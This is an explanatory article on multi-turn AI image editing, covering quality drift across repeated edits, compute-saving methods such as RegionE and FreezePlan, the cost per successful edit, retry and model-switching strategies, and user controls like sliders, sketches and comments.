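If errors build up because each edit starts from a flawed copy, giving the editor the original picture every time might help. Dorfman and colleagues tried this in a variant of ACEdit whose student received both the original and the previous result. Image quality rose from 3.19 to 3.46 and consistency from 3.85 to 4.08, but the score for following instructions fell from 3.38 to 2.80.

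The editor had begun to undo earlier edits. In one series, the third edit turned a blue stool yellow, but by the sixth the stool was blue again. The sixth edit also turned a red ball green, and by the eighth the ball was red again. In the kitchen picture, the user might shrink the clock, then ask for a green door and get the big clock back.

The likely reason is that the student received only the latest instruction. If a stool is blue in the original and yellow in the previous result, the user may have asked for yellow or the colours may have drifted. An editor can't tell which from the two pictures alone, so one that has learned to rely on the original will sometimes undo a change the user wanted.

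The consistency score doesn't measure this problem, because it covers only what the instructions leave unchanged. When the judge compared original photographs with themselves, it gave them a perfect 5 for consistency and a 1 for following instructions. An editor's scores move towards these values as its output slips back towards the original.

Giving the editor the instructions as well as the pictures may help. Zhao and colleagues tested VINCIE, an editor designed to receive the whole history of a series. It succeeded through ten edits in 47 percent of the LME-Bench series when given the full history, and in 9 percent when given only the previous result. Part of the gap arises because VINCIE wasn't designed to work from the previous result alone. Still, the history shows which changes the user requested, information that the ACEdit variant lacked.

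Another option is to go back to the original image each time and request all the edits so far at once. This avoids accumulated errors, but the editor has to redraw every earlier change, so a lamp the user liked after the third edit could look different after the fourth.

Leaving the original out doesn't fully protect earlier edits either. In one of Dorfman and colleagues' examples, the request "Make the hiker smile" also removed sunglasses that an earlier edit had added. This happened both before and after ACEdit training.

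The number of edits matters less when nothing in the picture has to stay the same throughout. Dorfman and colleagues had the ordinary four-step FLUX.2 Klein make 40 edits in a row, switching repeatedly between a dog and a cat and between a living room and a beach. The last pictures looked about as clean as the first. Each switch replaced the old content before its errors could build up, although the dog and the room looked different every time they returned. Keeping the same kitchen through a series of edits is much harder.

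### Damage that goes unnoticed

In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) asked Nano Banana Pro for an exact copy of a picture, then a copy of that copy, and so on for 100 steps. They did this five times for each of 12 detailed pictures, including moss on tree bark and a peacock feather. After about 5 to 10 steps the damage was obvious, with noise across the picture and fine texture lost.

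This seems to contradict LME-Bench, where none of Nano Banana Pro's series collapsed within ten edits. But LME-Bench has a higher bar for damage. Clearly visible noise that doesn't dominate the picture isn't enough by itself to count as collapse. The copying test also used larger pictures, which Tang and colleagues chose because their textures are hard to reproduce.

Asking the model to remove the noise at every step didn't preserve the pictures. The results also got worse when Tang and colleagues made a series of additions in a single conversation, where the earlier clean pictures were still available. New objects sometimes looked cleaner than the noisy background around them, much as the replaced dogs and cats stayed clean.

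The model also made mistakes when given a series of simple requests. In one series, each request was to add an apple to a table. When there were seven apples, the model's summary of its reasoning gave the new count as eight three times in a row, but the image still showed seven. On the next request, the model added a whole row of apples. When asked to add different fruits one by one, it sometimes replaced a fruit that was already there.

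Automatic checks missed much of the damage. Tang and colleagues tested 23 measures that rate a picture's quality without comparing it to an original, and 21 of them gave at least one badly degraded copy a better score than the first copy. BRISQUE, a widely used measure on which lower is better, went from 34.1 for one clean picture to −9.8 after 20 copies. Only RALI and VisualQuality-R1, two recent measures built on large vision-language models, detected the decline in every picture. The model's own reasoning summaries first mentioned noise after 20 to 37 steps on average, depending on the picture, long after a person would have noticed it.

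A product that relies on such checks could keep editing a ruined picture. The damage can also get into training data. Tang and colleagues found distorted textures and faces in the multi-edit part of *Pico-Banana-400K*, especially after five or six edits. An editor trained on those examples could learn to reproduce the distortions.

Drift can also make a picture look better. In the test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-Image-1's first edit raised a learned measure of visual appeal from about 4.4 to 6.7, because the model tended to beautify the whole picture. Someone who asked only for a smaller clock may not want the rest of the kitchen beautified. *Agent Banana* (2026) describes a slower version, in which areas that should stay the same gradually take on the textures and style that the generator tends to produce. Each result looks realistic by itself. One common similarity measure even improved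 as the edits went on, although the pictures were becoming less faithful to the original.

One of the few comparisons of the newest products is the Rapidata ranking mentioned earlier, which Ideogram posts on the page promoting its own model. AlternativeTo's *Ideogram 4.6 brings multi-step image edits up to 4K* (2026) dates the snapshot to 17 November, two days before Ideogram 4.6 came out. Seedream 5.5 is third with 1,805 points, plus or minus 29, which is clearly behind Ideogram 4.6 and just outside the margin of Ideogram 4.5. FLUX 3 Image is fourth. No OpenAI or Google model is in the top four, although theirs were the strongest in LME-Bench. The scores don't show how many edits a picture can go through before the damage becomes visible.

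## What does it cost to redo part of a picture?

An ordinary image-editing model needs about as much computing to shrink the clock in a picture of a kitchen as to redraw the whole kitchen. Someone then has to check the result and try again if it's wrong, which can cost more than the computing.

### The whole picture at every step

A transformer works on tokens, which here are small square pieces of the latent. *FullFlow* (2026) explains that Stable Diffusion 3's autoencoder shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of eight, and that each token covers two by two positions in the result. One token therefore represents 16 by 16 pixels. A picture 1,024 pixels a side has 64 × 64 tokens, or 4,096, which is typical of current designs. The kitchen clock, 80 pixels across, takes up about 25 of them. Stronger compression lowers the count. *EditVerse* (2025), which describes a model that edits both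 pictures and video, estimates that an autoencoder with a factor of sixteen would cut the model's tokens to about a quarter as many.

An edit to 5 percent of the kitchen picture covers about 205 tokens, but the editor updates all 4,096 at every step. Many editors also add the source image's tokens, which brings the total to 8,192. Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the tokens raises the number of pairs from about 17 million to 67 million, while the computation in the rest of the network only doubles. *Latent Fusion* (2026) estimates that adding the source tokens makes each step take two to four times as much computation. Its editor avoids this by stacking each source token onto the new picture's token at the same place, so the sequence stays the same length.

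Qwen-Image-2.1 also saves work by processing the instruction and the source image once, storing the results, and computing only the new picture's tokens at each step. Even so, Li and Yang (2026), in *Freeze What Is Settled, Cache What Is Smooth*, timed an edit at 24.5 seconds on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. Each of the 40 steps took a little under 0.6 seconds, and encoding the text and running the autoencoder together took about 1.5 seconds.

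Larger pictures take much more computation. Doubling both sides gives four times as many tokens and sixteen times as many pairs of tokens. *Efficient and Faithful High-Resolution Image Editing with Sparse Cross-Resolution Denoising* (2026) reports a test in which a single pass through the network for a 4K picture took 17.3 seconds, including 15.2 for attention. Editing a small window of a large photograph, as Ideogram's product does, avoids most of this work.

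### Recomputing only the changed area

Most of the computation seems unnecessary when an edit changes only a small part of a picture. *RegionCache* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) compared successive pictures in five collections of edits and found that 81 to 93 percent of the picture stayed the same on average. An editor that recomputed only the 5 percent of a picture being changed might run up to twenty times as fast, but the gains in practice have been much smaller.

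Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RegionE*, describe a method that works with existing editors and needs no training or mask. For an edit of 28 steps, it does the following:

1. It runs the first six steps on the whole picture, because the network's estimates are unstable at the start.
2. It predicts the finished latent in a single jump and compares it with the source image. Tokens that match closely count as unedited.
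3. It accepts the prediction for the unedited tokens and continues step by step with the others.
4. It runs one step in the middle on the whole picture to refresh its stored information, and the last two to smooth the seams.

In the notation used earlier for flow matching, the jump is

$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t + (1-t)\,v$$

A fifth of the way along, the number that started at −0.4 and had to end at 1.2 is −0.08. Its velocity is 1.6, so the jump gives −0.08 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.2. This works well for an area like the kettle, because the source image already shows what belongs there and the velocity hardly changes. Where the clock has to shrink, the network's estimate keeps changing as the picture takes shape, so an early jump would give the wrong value.

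RegionE stores what the other tokens contributed to attention in the last full step and reuses it so that the clock's tokens still match their surroundings. When Chen and colleagues left this out, the edit ran slightly faster, but GPT-4o's overall rating of the results fell from 6.95 to 5.19 out of 10.

The full method made three editors more than twice as fast on an H800, a data-centre processor:

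| Editor | Ordinary time | With RegionE | Speed-up | GPT-4o score before | GPT-4o score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step1X-Edit | 27.9 s | 10.9 s | 2.57× | 6.91 | 6.95 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 14.7 s | 6.1 s | 2.41× | 6.50 | 6.54 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 32.1 s | 15.6 s | 2.06× | 7.70 | 7.73 |

The PSNR between the fast and ordinary results was 30.5 to 32.1 decibels, which corresponds to an error of about 6 to 8 out of 255. FLUX's autoencoders change a photograph by about the same amount. The judge saw no loss of quality in the fast results.

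RegionE gets this speed partly by leaving areas out and partly by reusing the network's estimate from one step to the next when that estimate is changing slowly. Without the reuse, Step1X-Edit was only 1.73 times as fast. With both shortcuts, restyling a whole picture took 11.8 seconds, not much longer than the 10.5 seconds for removing an object.

The full steps limit how much faster an edit can run. When Li and Yang adapted RegionE to Qwen-Image-2.1, 13 of its 40 steps were full. Those steps and the fixed work take about 9 seconds, so the edit could run at most 2.7 times as fast even if everything else took no time, and they measured a speedup of 2.70 times. Their own method, FreezePlan, has only five full steps and ran 5.05 times as fast, which brings an edit down to about 5 seconds. Its results differed from the ordinary ones by about 8 out of 255. TaylorSeer, which predicts later steps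 from earlier ones across the whole picture, differed by about 17 at the same speed.

FreezePlan also has limits. In a quarter of the test edits, so much of the picture changed that FreezePlan left no part of it out. Small new objects sometimes had a faint ghost around them.

These error figures compare the fast result with the slow one, which the user never sees. The user cares whether the clock shrank and the kitchen stayed the same. When Li and Yang simply ran six steps instead of 40, the edits were quite different from the ordinary results but still plausible, and the judge's score fell by only 0.23 points.

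Skipping an area can even protect it, if the system copies the source image there instead of using the model's prediction. *SpotEdit* does this, and reports that it made FLUX.1 Kontext 1.7 to 1.9 times as fast. In Li and Yang's tests, copying left an error of about 5.5 out of 255 in areas that should not have changed, compared with about 8 for both the prediction and the ordinary editor. But FreezePlan's edits scored 0.40 points below the ordinary ones when it used copying, and 0.06 points below when it used predictions.

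Over a series of edits, a system can also reuse work from the previous edit. RegionCache stores the network's internal results and reuses them for areas whose description hasn't changed, which made image generation 1.43 to 2.55 times as fast. Li and colleagues tested it on PixArt-α, which draws from a full description, so RegionCache compares two complete prompts. A request like "make the clock smaller" doesn't give it a second full description to compare.

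### When a shortcut loses the edit

These methods have to decide early which areas will change, and a small change is easy to miss. *SpecEdit* (2026) looks for the changed area in a very small draft of the finished picture. Other methods measure how much each token's predicted result is still changing. *Every Edit Its Own Budget* (Nath, Kumar and Lall, 2026) shows that a single threshold for the whole picture can stop work on a small object before its edit is complete. If the clock's tokens have changed only slightly by then, the system treats them as settled and the clock stays the same size. A shortcut can therefore cause under-editing where the full process would have made the edit successfully.

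They tested this on 262 pictures, each with about eight requested edits, running FLUX.2 Klein at 3.5 times its usual speed. With a single threshold, the shortcut lost 33 percent of the edits to objects smaller than 1 percent of the picture and 14 percent of those to objects larger than 8 percent. The kitchen clock would be in the smaller group. Their method, TIDE, uses attention to find which tokens belong to each part of the request and gives each part its own threshold. That reduced the losses to 17 and 6 percent.

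A model judge counted the lost edits, and it was too strict. Human raters agreed with only about a third of its verdicts that an edit was missing. In the sample they checked, the raters still found more lost edits with the single threshold (49) than with TIDE (15).

The same pictures with Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 gave these results, out of 2,095 requested edits:

| Method | Speed-up | Edits lost |
|---|---|---|
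| TIDE | 3.48× | 59 |
| Fewer steps, whole picture | 3.20× | 63 |
| RegionE | 1.53× | 187 |
| SpotEdit | 2.28× | 546 |

This is a hard test for RegionE and SpotEdit, because eight edits can cover much of a picture. With one edit per picture, RegionE lost only 7 edits and TIDE lost 3, but SpotEdit still lost 36. Running fewer steps did almost as well as TIDE in both tests, without deciding which areas matter.

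Models trained to draw in a few steps leave even less computation to save. On an A100, a data-centre processor, TIDE made the four-step version of FLUX.2 Klein 1.74 times as fast, while cutting the four steps to two made it 1.73 times as fast. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the steps is the better choice for this model up to about that speed. Computing only part of the picture therefore mainly helps slow editors that take many steps.

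### What a usable edit costs

A price per image doesn't include the failed attempts or the time someone spends checking them. In *HYPE-EDIT-1*, Chan and Allen (2026) estimated both. They ran seven models on 100 marketing and design tasks, such as "Add a handle to the mug. Keep everything else the same." Each model made ten attempts at every task. Five people judged each picture without knowing which model had made it, and the majority decided whether it passed.

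Chan and Allen work for Sourceful, which sells Riverflow, the model that ranked first. Sourceful also created the tasks, so they may suit its model. Half of the tasks are public, which lets others repeat that part of the test.

The cost estimate assumes that a user stops after four attempts. If a model's pass rate on task $t$ is $p_t$, the chance of success within four attempts, $S_t$, and the average number of attempts, $E_t$, are

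$$S_t = 1-(1-p_t)^4 \qquad\qquad E_t = \frac{1-(1-p_t)^4}{p_t}$$

For a pass rate of 50 percent, these are 94 percent and 1.9 attempts. If the model never passes, the user makes all four attempts for nothing. Averaging both quantities over all the tasks gives the cost of one successful edit:

$$C = \frac{\bar{E}\,(c+r)}{\bar{S}}$$

Here $c$ is the price of an image and $r$ is the cost of reviewing it. Chan and Allen allow 20 seconds at $50 an hour, which is about $0.28. The prices are from early 2026:

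| Model | Price per image | Pass rate | Success within four | Average attempts | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverflow 2 (beta) | $0.15 | 82.7% | 90.5% | 1.40 | $0.66 |
| Nano Banana Pro | $0.134 | 63.8% | 79.9% | 1.85 | $0.95 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | $0.17 | 61.2% | 70.3% | 2.04 | $1.30 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | $0.03 | 45.4% | 57.4% | 2.48 | $1.33 |
| Seedream 4.5 | $0.04 | 34.4% | 59.9% | 2.63 | $1.39 |
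| FLUX.2 Max | $0.10 | 45.7% | 63.8% | 2.38 | $1.41 |
| Seedream 4.0 | $0.03 | 35.6% | 57.4% | 2.64 | $1.42 |

Newer versions of most of these models have since come out, so the totals are dated, but the method works with any prices.

Seedream 4.0 is tied for the lowest price per image but has the highest cost per success. Each Seedream attempt costs $0.308, including review, compared with $0.412 for Nano Banana Pro. But Seedream needs more attempts and succeeds on fewer tasks, so it requires more reviews and produces fewer usable pictures. If reviews were free, Seedream would cost about $0.14 per success and Nano Banana Pro about $0.31. Nano Banana Pro becomes cheaper per success once a review takes longer than about five and a half seconds.

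Review makes up most of the cost of an attempt for every model in the table. At a price of $0.04 per image, an attempt costs $0.318. If a shortcut halved the cost of generating the image and the provider passed on the saving, the attempt would cost $0.298, only 6 percent less. If 60 percent of attempts normally pass, a drop to 56 percent would cancel the saving.

Speed is worth much more to someone who waits for the edit. The formula leaves out waiting time, and at $50 an hour, the 24.5 seconds for an edit with Qwen-Image-2.1 would cost $0.34, more than the review. The formula also leaves out the case where all four attempts fail and the user may have to pay a retoucher or do without the change.

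### Why a failed edit tends to fail again

Seedream 4.5 passed at least once in ten attempts on only 77 percent of the tasks, according to the full results of *Hype Edit 1 Benchmark* (Allen, 2026), published on Riverflow's website. If every attempt had the same chance of success, it would have done so on 98.5 percent. Its successes were instead concentrated on some tasks, while it failed every attempt on others.

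Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RetryRoute*, tested how often a retry fixes a failed edit, using six open editing models, some faster variants of them, three benchmarks and two model judges. In every combination they tested, a retry after a failure succeeded only 17 to 53 percent as often as a first try. FLUX.2 Klein, for example, passed 67 percent of edits on the first try, but when it retried the ones it had failed, it passed only 15 percent. Another model passed 45 percent of those same failed edits.

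A failed edit is evidence that the request is hard for this model. The failure doesn't make the model worse, because each retry starts afresh. Suppose a model always succeeds on half of the requests it receives and has a 21 percent chance of success on each attempt at the other half. About 60 percent of its first attempts succeed, but every failed edit belongs to the hard half, so a retry has a 21 percent chance of success.

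Cui and colleagues prove a general version of this. If $q$ is the model's chance of success on a particular request, $p$ is the average of $q$ over all requests, and attempts at the same request are independent, the chance that a retry succeeds after one failure is

$$p' = p - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{1-p}$$

In the example, $p$ is 0.605 and the variance of $q$ is 0.156, so $p' = 0.605 - 0.156/0.395 = 0.21$. If all requests were equally hard, the variance would be zero and a retry would be as likely to succeed as a first try.

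This makes repeated attempts more expensive. Take an attempt that costs $0.318 with the review, a first-try rate of 60 percent, and a limit of four attempts:

| | Retries succeed 60% of the time | Retries succeed 21% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per request | 1.62 | 1.97 |
| Requests that succeed | 97% | 80% |
| Cost per request | $0.52 | $0.63 |
| Cost per success | $0.53 | $0.78 |

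If each retry succeeds 21 percent of the time, the share of requests that fail all four attempts is 0.4 × 0.79³, or about 20 percent. Each success then costs almost 50 percent more than it would if retries were independent.

The HYPE-EDIT-1 estimates already allow for much of this, because Chan and Allen calculate attempts and successes separately for each task. They assume that repeated attempts at the same task are independent, but not that all tasks are equally hard. Dividing the cost of an attempt by the overall pass rate would ignore the differences in difficulty between tasks. For Seedream 4.5, that would give $0.318/0.344, or $0.92 per success, instead of $1.39.

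### Retrying, rewording or switching models

In the worked example, each additional success from a retry costs $0.318/0.21, or about $1.51. Suppose the user instead switches to another model after the first failure, at Nano Banana Pro's price of $0.412 per attempt. If that model solved 45 percent of the failed edits, as in the FLUX.2 Klein case, each additional success would cost about $0.92. One attempt with the first model, followed by one with the second if it fails, would succeed on 78 percent of requests, at $0.62 per success. Four attempts with the first model would succeed only slightly more often and would cost more. This combination of figures is hypothetical, but the measured results also favour switching, because a second model solves more of the failed edits than a retry does.

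Switching models doesn't fully solve the problem, because some requests are hard for several models. On one benchmark, a fast version of Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 passed 73 percent of all edits but only 44 percent of those that FLUX.2 Klein had failed.

A model that needs little computing can be worth retrying after it fails. On Cui and colleagues' hardware, FLUX.2 Klein needs about 6 seconds of computing per edit, compared with 40 for the fast Qwen version, and each check adds about 10 seconds. After one failure, getting a successful edit from either model took about 110 seconds of computing on average. After two failures, FLUX.2 Klein needed about twice as long, so switching models was the better choice.

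Their system, RetryRoute, makes this decision after every failure. It uses records of past attempts to estimate each model's chance of success given the failures so far, then retries, switches or gives up. In one example, where the task was to replace a printed word, it switched models after a single failure. In another, it kept trying FLUX.2 Klein, which turned a ram into ceramic on the fifth attempt. With an average of 50 seconds of computing per request, RetryRoute succeeded on 89 percent of the English requests from one benchmark, compared with 82 percent for retrying a single model. Across all eight groups of tests, it beat the strongest earlier method by an average of 2.8 percentage points.

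Rewording the request helped much less than switching models. Cui and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B reword the request before each retry, which changed the success rate by about −3 to +3 points compared with retrying the same model without rewording. With FLUX.2 Klein, rewording worked slightly worse when the language model also saw the failed picture and its score. Adding rewording to RetryRoute raised the success rate by at most 2.2 points. At small budgets, though, rewording did about as well as RetryRoute, so it's reasonable to try when no other model is available. A person who can see exactly what went wrong might reword a request better than this small model did.

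An earlier system, *CoSTA* (Gupta, Velaga and colleagues, 2025), treats switching as a search problem. Its agent breaks a complicated request into smaller jobs and looks for a sequence of tools with a good balance of cost and quality. If a result fails its quality check, the agent tries the same tool with different settings. If that keeps failing, it tries a different sequence of tools.

On a shared service, retries also delay other users. Cui and colleagues simulated a service with three processors, where each edit had to succeed within five minutes. When requests were infrequent, the best fixed plan was to try FLUX.2 Klein six times and then switch to the fast Qwen version, which delivered 83 percent of edits in time. With three times as many requests, that plan delivered only 9 percent, while a plan that switched after the first failure delivered 74 percent. RetryRoute includes the current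 waiting time when it compares models, so it changes its plan when the service gets busy.

### Why a late success deserves another look

In these tests, an automatic judge decided when to stop. A second judge confirmed 84 to 93 percent of the edits that passed on the first try, but only 51 to 75 percent of those that passed after a failure.

A judge can produce this pattern even if it is equally accurate every time. Suppose it accepts every good edit and 5 percent of the bad ones. Of 100 first tries with a 60 percent success rate, it accepts 60 good edits and 2 bad ones, so about 3 percent of the edits it accepts are bad. Of 100 retries with a 21 percent success rate, it accepts 21 good edits and about 4 bad ones, so about 16 percent are bad.

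The second judge makes mistakes too, so some of the edits it rejected were probably fine. But an automatic system that keeps trying until something passes will sometimes stop at a picture that is still wrong. Cui and colleagues recommend a stricter standard for edits that pass on later attempts. The system would then also reject more good edits, and each rejection means paying for another attempt.

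## Which controls help users get the picture they want?

Retrying or switching models helps more when the system draws badly than when the user can't get across which picture they want. The model might be able to draw the kitchen with the clock at exactly the right size, but nothing the user types leads to that picture. In that case the model is capable but has poor steerability, which is how well a user can guide it to a result they have in mind.

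Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two mathematically. If $r(x)$ is how much the user values picture $x$, $X$ is the set of all possible pictures, $S$ is the set that the model can produce, and $h$ is the picture the user ends up with, then

$$\max_{X} r - r(h) = \left[\max_{X} r - \max_{S} r\right] + \left[\max_{S} r - r(h)\right]$$

The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. Suppose the ideal picture of a kitchen is worth 10 to the user, the best one the model can draw is worth 9, and the user ends up with one worth 4. The producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 5, so most of the loss comes from steering.

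Poor steerability isn't necessarily the user's fault. The set $S$ includes pictures that the model produces only rarely, so if a clear request usually fails but occasionally works, the failures also count as a steerability gap. A model can also be perfectly steerable but almost useless if it can produce only one picture.

### Trying to reproduce a picture

Measuring steerability separately requires a target picture that the model can produce. Vafa and colleagues therefore had each model generate its own targets from existing captions. They showed each target, without its caption, to a person who had five attempts to reproduce it by prompting the same model, seeing each result before writing the next prompt. Other people then judged how closely the results matched the targets.

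The study covered ten models, 554 targets and 277 people writing prompts. The judges said they would be dissatisfied with 60 percent of the results and very satisfied with 10 percent. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family.

People's descriptions were only part of the problem. Judges also compared each prompt with both pictures, and 54 percent of the time they thought the first prompt fit the target better than it fit the picture it had produced. For the fifth prompt, the figure was 62 percent. A model that followed its prompts well should score below 50 percent, because each result should fit its own prompt at least as well as the target does. The later prompts seem to have described the targets better without the pictures improving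 as much.

Some of the improvement was also luck. Vafa and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite people's first prompts without seeing the target or any of the results. Its best pictures improved 52 percent as much as people's best attempts when it made the same number of rewrites as they had, and 87 percent as much when it made 20. Much of what looks like learning to write prompts may therefore come from having several chances.

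Random noise adds to the difficulty, since even the original caption would give a different picture with a different seed. Limiting one model to a single seed made it easier to steer but reduced the range of pictures it could produce. In another test, letting people choose the seed made no significant difference, presumably because they couldn't tell which one would help.

Every prompt in the test started a new picture, so the 60 percent isn't a failure rate for edits. People couldn't keep a good picture of a kitchen and correct only the clock. The models, which include DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, are also old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with models from 2026.

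### Choosing pictures instead of rewriting prompts

In a second experiment, with 500 people, Vafa and colleagues replaced prompt-writing with a choice between pictures. After a first prompt, the system made two variations of the current picture by slightly shifting the picture's starting noise and the encoded prompt. The person chose one of them or kept the current picture, and the process repeated.

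In one version the shifts were random. In the other, the system had learned how large to make them, depending on the round and on whether the person had accepted the last suggestion. It learned this from a simulated user that always picked the picture closest to the target. The targets were either pictures from ordinary captions or abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe:

| Method | Average gain, captions | Runs that improved | Average gain, tiles | Runs that improved |
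|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting prompts | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
| Choosing, random shifts | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Choosing, learned shifts | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

The gains measure how much closer the last picture was to the target than the first, according to an automatic measure called DreamSim. The average gain from choosing with learned shifts was more than double the gain from rewriting prompts, but the gain from rewriting prompts was small and uncertain. The learned version may also have had an advantage because DreamSim was used in its training as well as in the scoring. The experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, so it supports choosing as a method but doesn't show how much it would help with a current model.

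Choosing may work better partly because it keeps most of the current picture, while a new prompt can lose what was already right. For the kitchen, a system could show three clocks of different widths, and the user could pick one without estimating a percentage. But choosing doesn't help if all three pictures have a bare wall.

### What each control settles

Other controls also let users show part of what they want. The table compares them by what they can tell the system about an edit:

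| Control | Misreading it can prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Marking an area | Changing the wrong object | The wrong operation or amount inside the area |
| Commenting on a spot | Changing the wrong object | The wrong amount, or changes elsewhere |
| Sketching | The wrong position, size or rough shape | Wrong materials or light, or copying the sketch too literally |
| Slider or number | The wrong amount | The wrong object, or an uneven scale |
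| Editable layers | The wrong object, and often the wrong operation | Badly filled gaps, shadows and reflections |
| Reference picture | The wrong appearance | Copying the wrong features of the reference |
| Undo and saved versions | None, but the user can recover from all of them | The same mistake on the next attempt |

This comparison is based on how the controls work, not on an experiment that tested them all on the same task. None of them lets a generator draw something it otherwise couldn't, so the clock can still disappear after the user circles it. Layers are a partial exception because they reuse the existing clock.

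Numbers are the most direct way to specify an amount. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) presents a method that gives a model the exact angles of a clock's hands. In its user study, 33 people each looked at 25 sets of five pictures and picked the clock that best showed the requested time. They chose this method's clock in 89.6 percent of cases over clocks from four models that had only the time in the prompt. The comparison used older models, and the best clock of five may still be slightly wrong. The study also didn't test control over the clock's size.

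Sliders let people adjust an amount by eye, but the picture should change evenly as the slider moves. *UniSlider* (2026) shows an example in which two other methods have dead zones, where moving the slider does almost nothing, followed by sudden jumps. On such a slider, the clock might stay the same from 20 to 40 and then shrink to half its width at 45. *UniSlider* reports that its own slider changes the picture much more evenly.

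A slider can also be based on a misreading of the user's request. In *SemanticSlider3D* (2026), which covers 3D objects, an AI model turns the user's word for an attribute into two opposite editing prompts and sets the slider's limits. The user doesn't see these steps. If the model misinterprets the word, every position on the slider is wrong. Some participants also wanted to go beyond the slider's limits.

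People may want both sliders and plain language. *InstructMesh* (2026) compared the two methods for editing 3D models that people intend to manufacture. Six of the 12 participants preferred sliders and six preferred language, and the two methods had the same average rating for control. All 12 wanted both in one tool. Some said language was better for large changes and sliders for small, precise ones.

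### When the system chooses the sliders

Photo software has so many sliders that finding the right one can be hard. In *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing*, Amin, Dutoit and colleagues (2026) describe Atelier, an editor in which a vision-language model picks the controls. They first interviewed eight people who edit pictures. These people often started with goals such as "warmer, darker, more dramatic" and only later thought about brightness or contrast.

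In one example, the user types "make the leaves pop", and Atelier offers two controls, leaf contrast and crisp detail, with starting values. Moving the leaf-contrast slider from 100 to 128 changes three ordinary settings together: contrast rises from 20 to 49, whites rise from 8 to 41, and blacks fall from −12 to −44. The user can open the control to adjust each setting separately, apply the control only to a selected object, or dismiss it to restore the previous values. The controls stay on the canvas, so the user can return to them later or connect them to another picture.

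Twelve intermediate and professional editors each worked on two photographs, one with the suggested controls and one without. Half started with the suggestions. They had about 20 minutes per photograph to correct a defect, improve one area without changing the background, and then develop a look of their own. Both versions of the software had ordinary sliders, object selection and a tool for generating new content, so the study compares ways of choosing controls rather than sliders with typed requests.

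Eleven of the 12 participants preferred the version with suggestions, and the other had no preference. Eight said it helped them explore ideas. Yet participants rated their control lower with the suggestions (p = 0.046). That result is only just significant in a small study with many comparisons, but when asked directly, six felt more in control without the suggestions and three felt more in control with them.

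The editors took about 17 minutes in both versions. With suggestions, they made 26 manual adjustments a minute, compared with 11 without. It isn't fully clear from the logs whether they were exploring more or correcting more. On average, they accepted only about a third of the suggestions unchanged.

In interviews, some participants said they didn't understand why Atelier had proposed a particular control or value. One wanted a green boat, and the system found the boat but didn't turn it green. Another moved the sliders to their limits and still found the effect too weak. Amin and colleagues conclude that people can adjust a suggestion without understanding it. One participant also worried about the influence of the suggestions, saying he had used his brain "a little less".

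### What people accept in their own photographs

Someone editing a personal photograph has no target picture to match, and may accept a result that would score poorly on a benchmark. In Wu and colleagues' study, each of the 12 participants brought three photographs, taken about one, five and ten years earlier. For each photograph, the researchers asked participants whether they wanted changes to reflect how they had felt, to share the memory, to display the picture, or to match what they remembered. Participants talked through their choices as they edited, and discussed the results in an interview.

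They made 133 edit requests, of which 16 were unsuccessful, meaning that the model made an irrelevant or mismatched change or no visible change at all. The study gives the number of requests of each type and the number of successful edits that participants rated. Subtracting one from the other shows where the failures were:

| Type of edit | Requests | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|
| Change something already there | 62 | 10 |
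| Add something | 33 | 4 |
| Remove something | 29 | 1 |
| Extend the scene | 9 | 1 |

The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the benchmarks in which altering something was harder than removing it. The overall 12 percent failure rate may be lower than the rate for first attempts, because participants could reword a request and the researchers counted only the final version.

It is also far below the 60 percent dissatisfaction in the test by Vafa and colleagues. This is understandable, because an editor starts from a photograph that is already mostly right, and here the person who made the request could decide what was good enough. One participant asked for a messy row of "Happy Birthday" balloons to be neat and complete. The model misspelled "Birthday" and changed other background details, so a strict judge would probably have failed the result, but she liked it because it was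 closer to the scene she remembered.

Participants' ratings of how real each result looked also reflected their concern about faces. On a scale where 3 meant as real as the original, edits to faces averaged 2.8, compared with 3.2 for changes to existing things and 4.3 for removals.

For the older study of Photoshop's Generative Fill, Swift and Chattopadhyay collected forum posts in November 2023 and analysed the 566 relevant ones. Besides small repairs such as removals, people especially praised the tool for extending a picture beyond its edges. They disagreed about using it to make new pictures from scratch, and some got around its limits by keeping each edit small. Forum posts can't establish how often the tool failed, but the favourite uses need few words of instruction because selecting a power line or an empty margin already makes the intended edit fairly clear.

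### Comments and sketches in ChatGPT

OpenAI added several of these controls to ChatGPT around the release of Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026. Users can place a comment on part of a picture, or use a tool called Sketch to draw a rough layout or shape that the model turns into a finished picture. OpenAI also released two versions of the model for developers. GPT-Image-2.5 Flare is the faster default, and GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst takes longer but gives "tighter control across edits".

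OpenAI also says that the model follows instructions more reliably over several edits and that each edit builds on earlier work "without degrading image quality over time", but gives no figures for either claim. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* repeats that edits are more consistent, but its measurements cover only harmful content.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 is out* describes a reviewer who used to give up and start again after ChatGPT misunderstood several typed corrections. With the new tools, the reviewer could click on an object and write "change this to blue". ChatGPT also saves every edit as a separate file, so users can go back to an earlier version. That matters in a long series of edits, because asking the model to undo a mistake redraws the picture again.

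The tools' names could mislead someone who wants a smaller clock. "Resize" changes the proportions of the whole picture, and "Erase" removes whatever the user brushes over. To shrink the clock, the user would have to put a comment on it or draw the new size.

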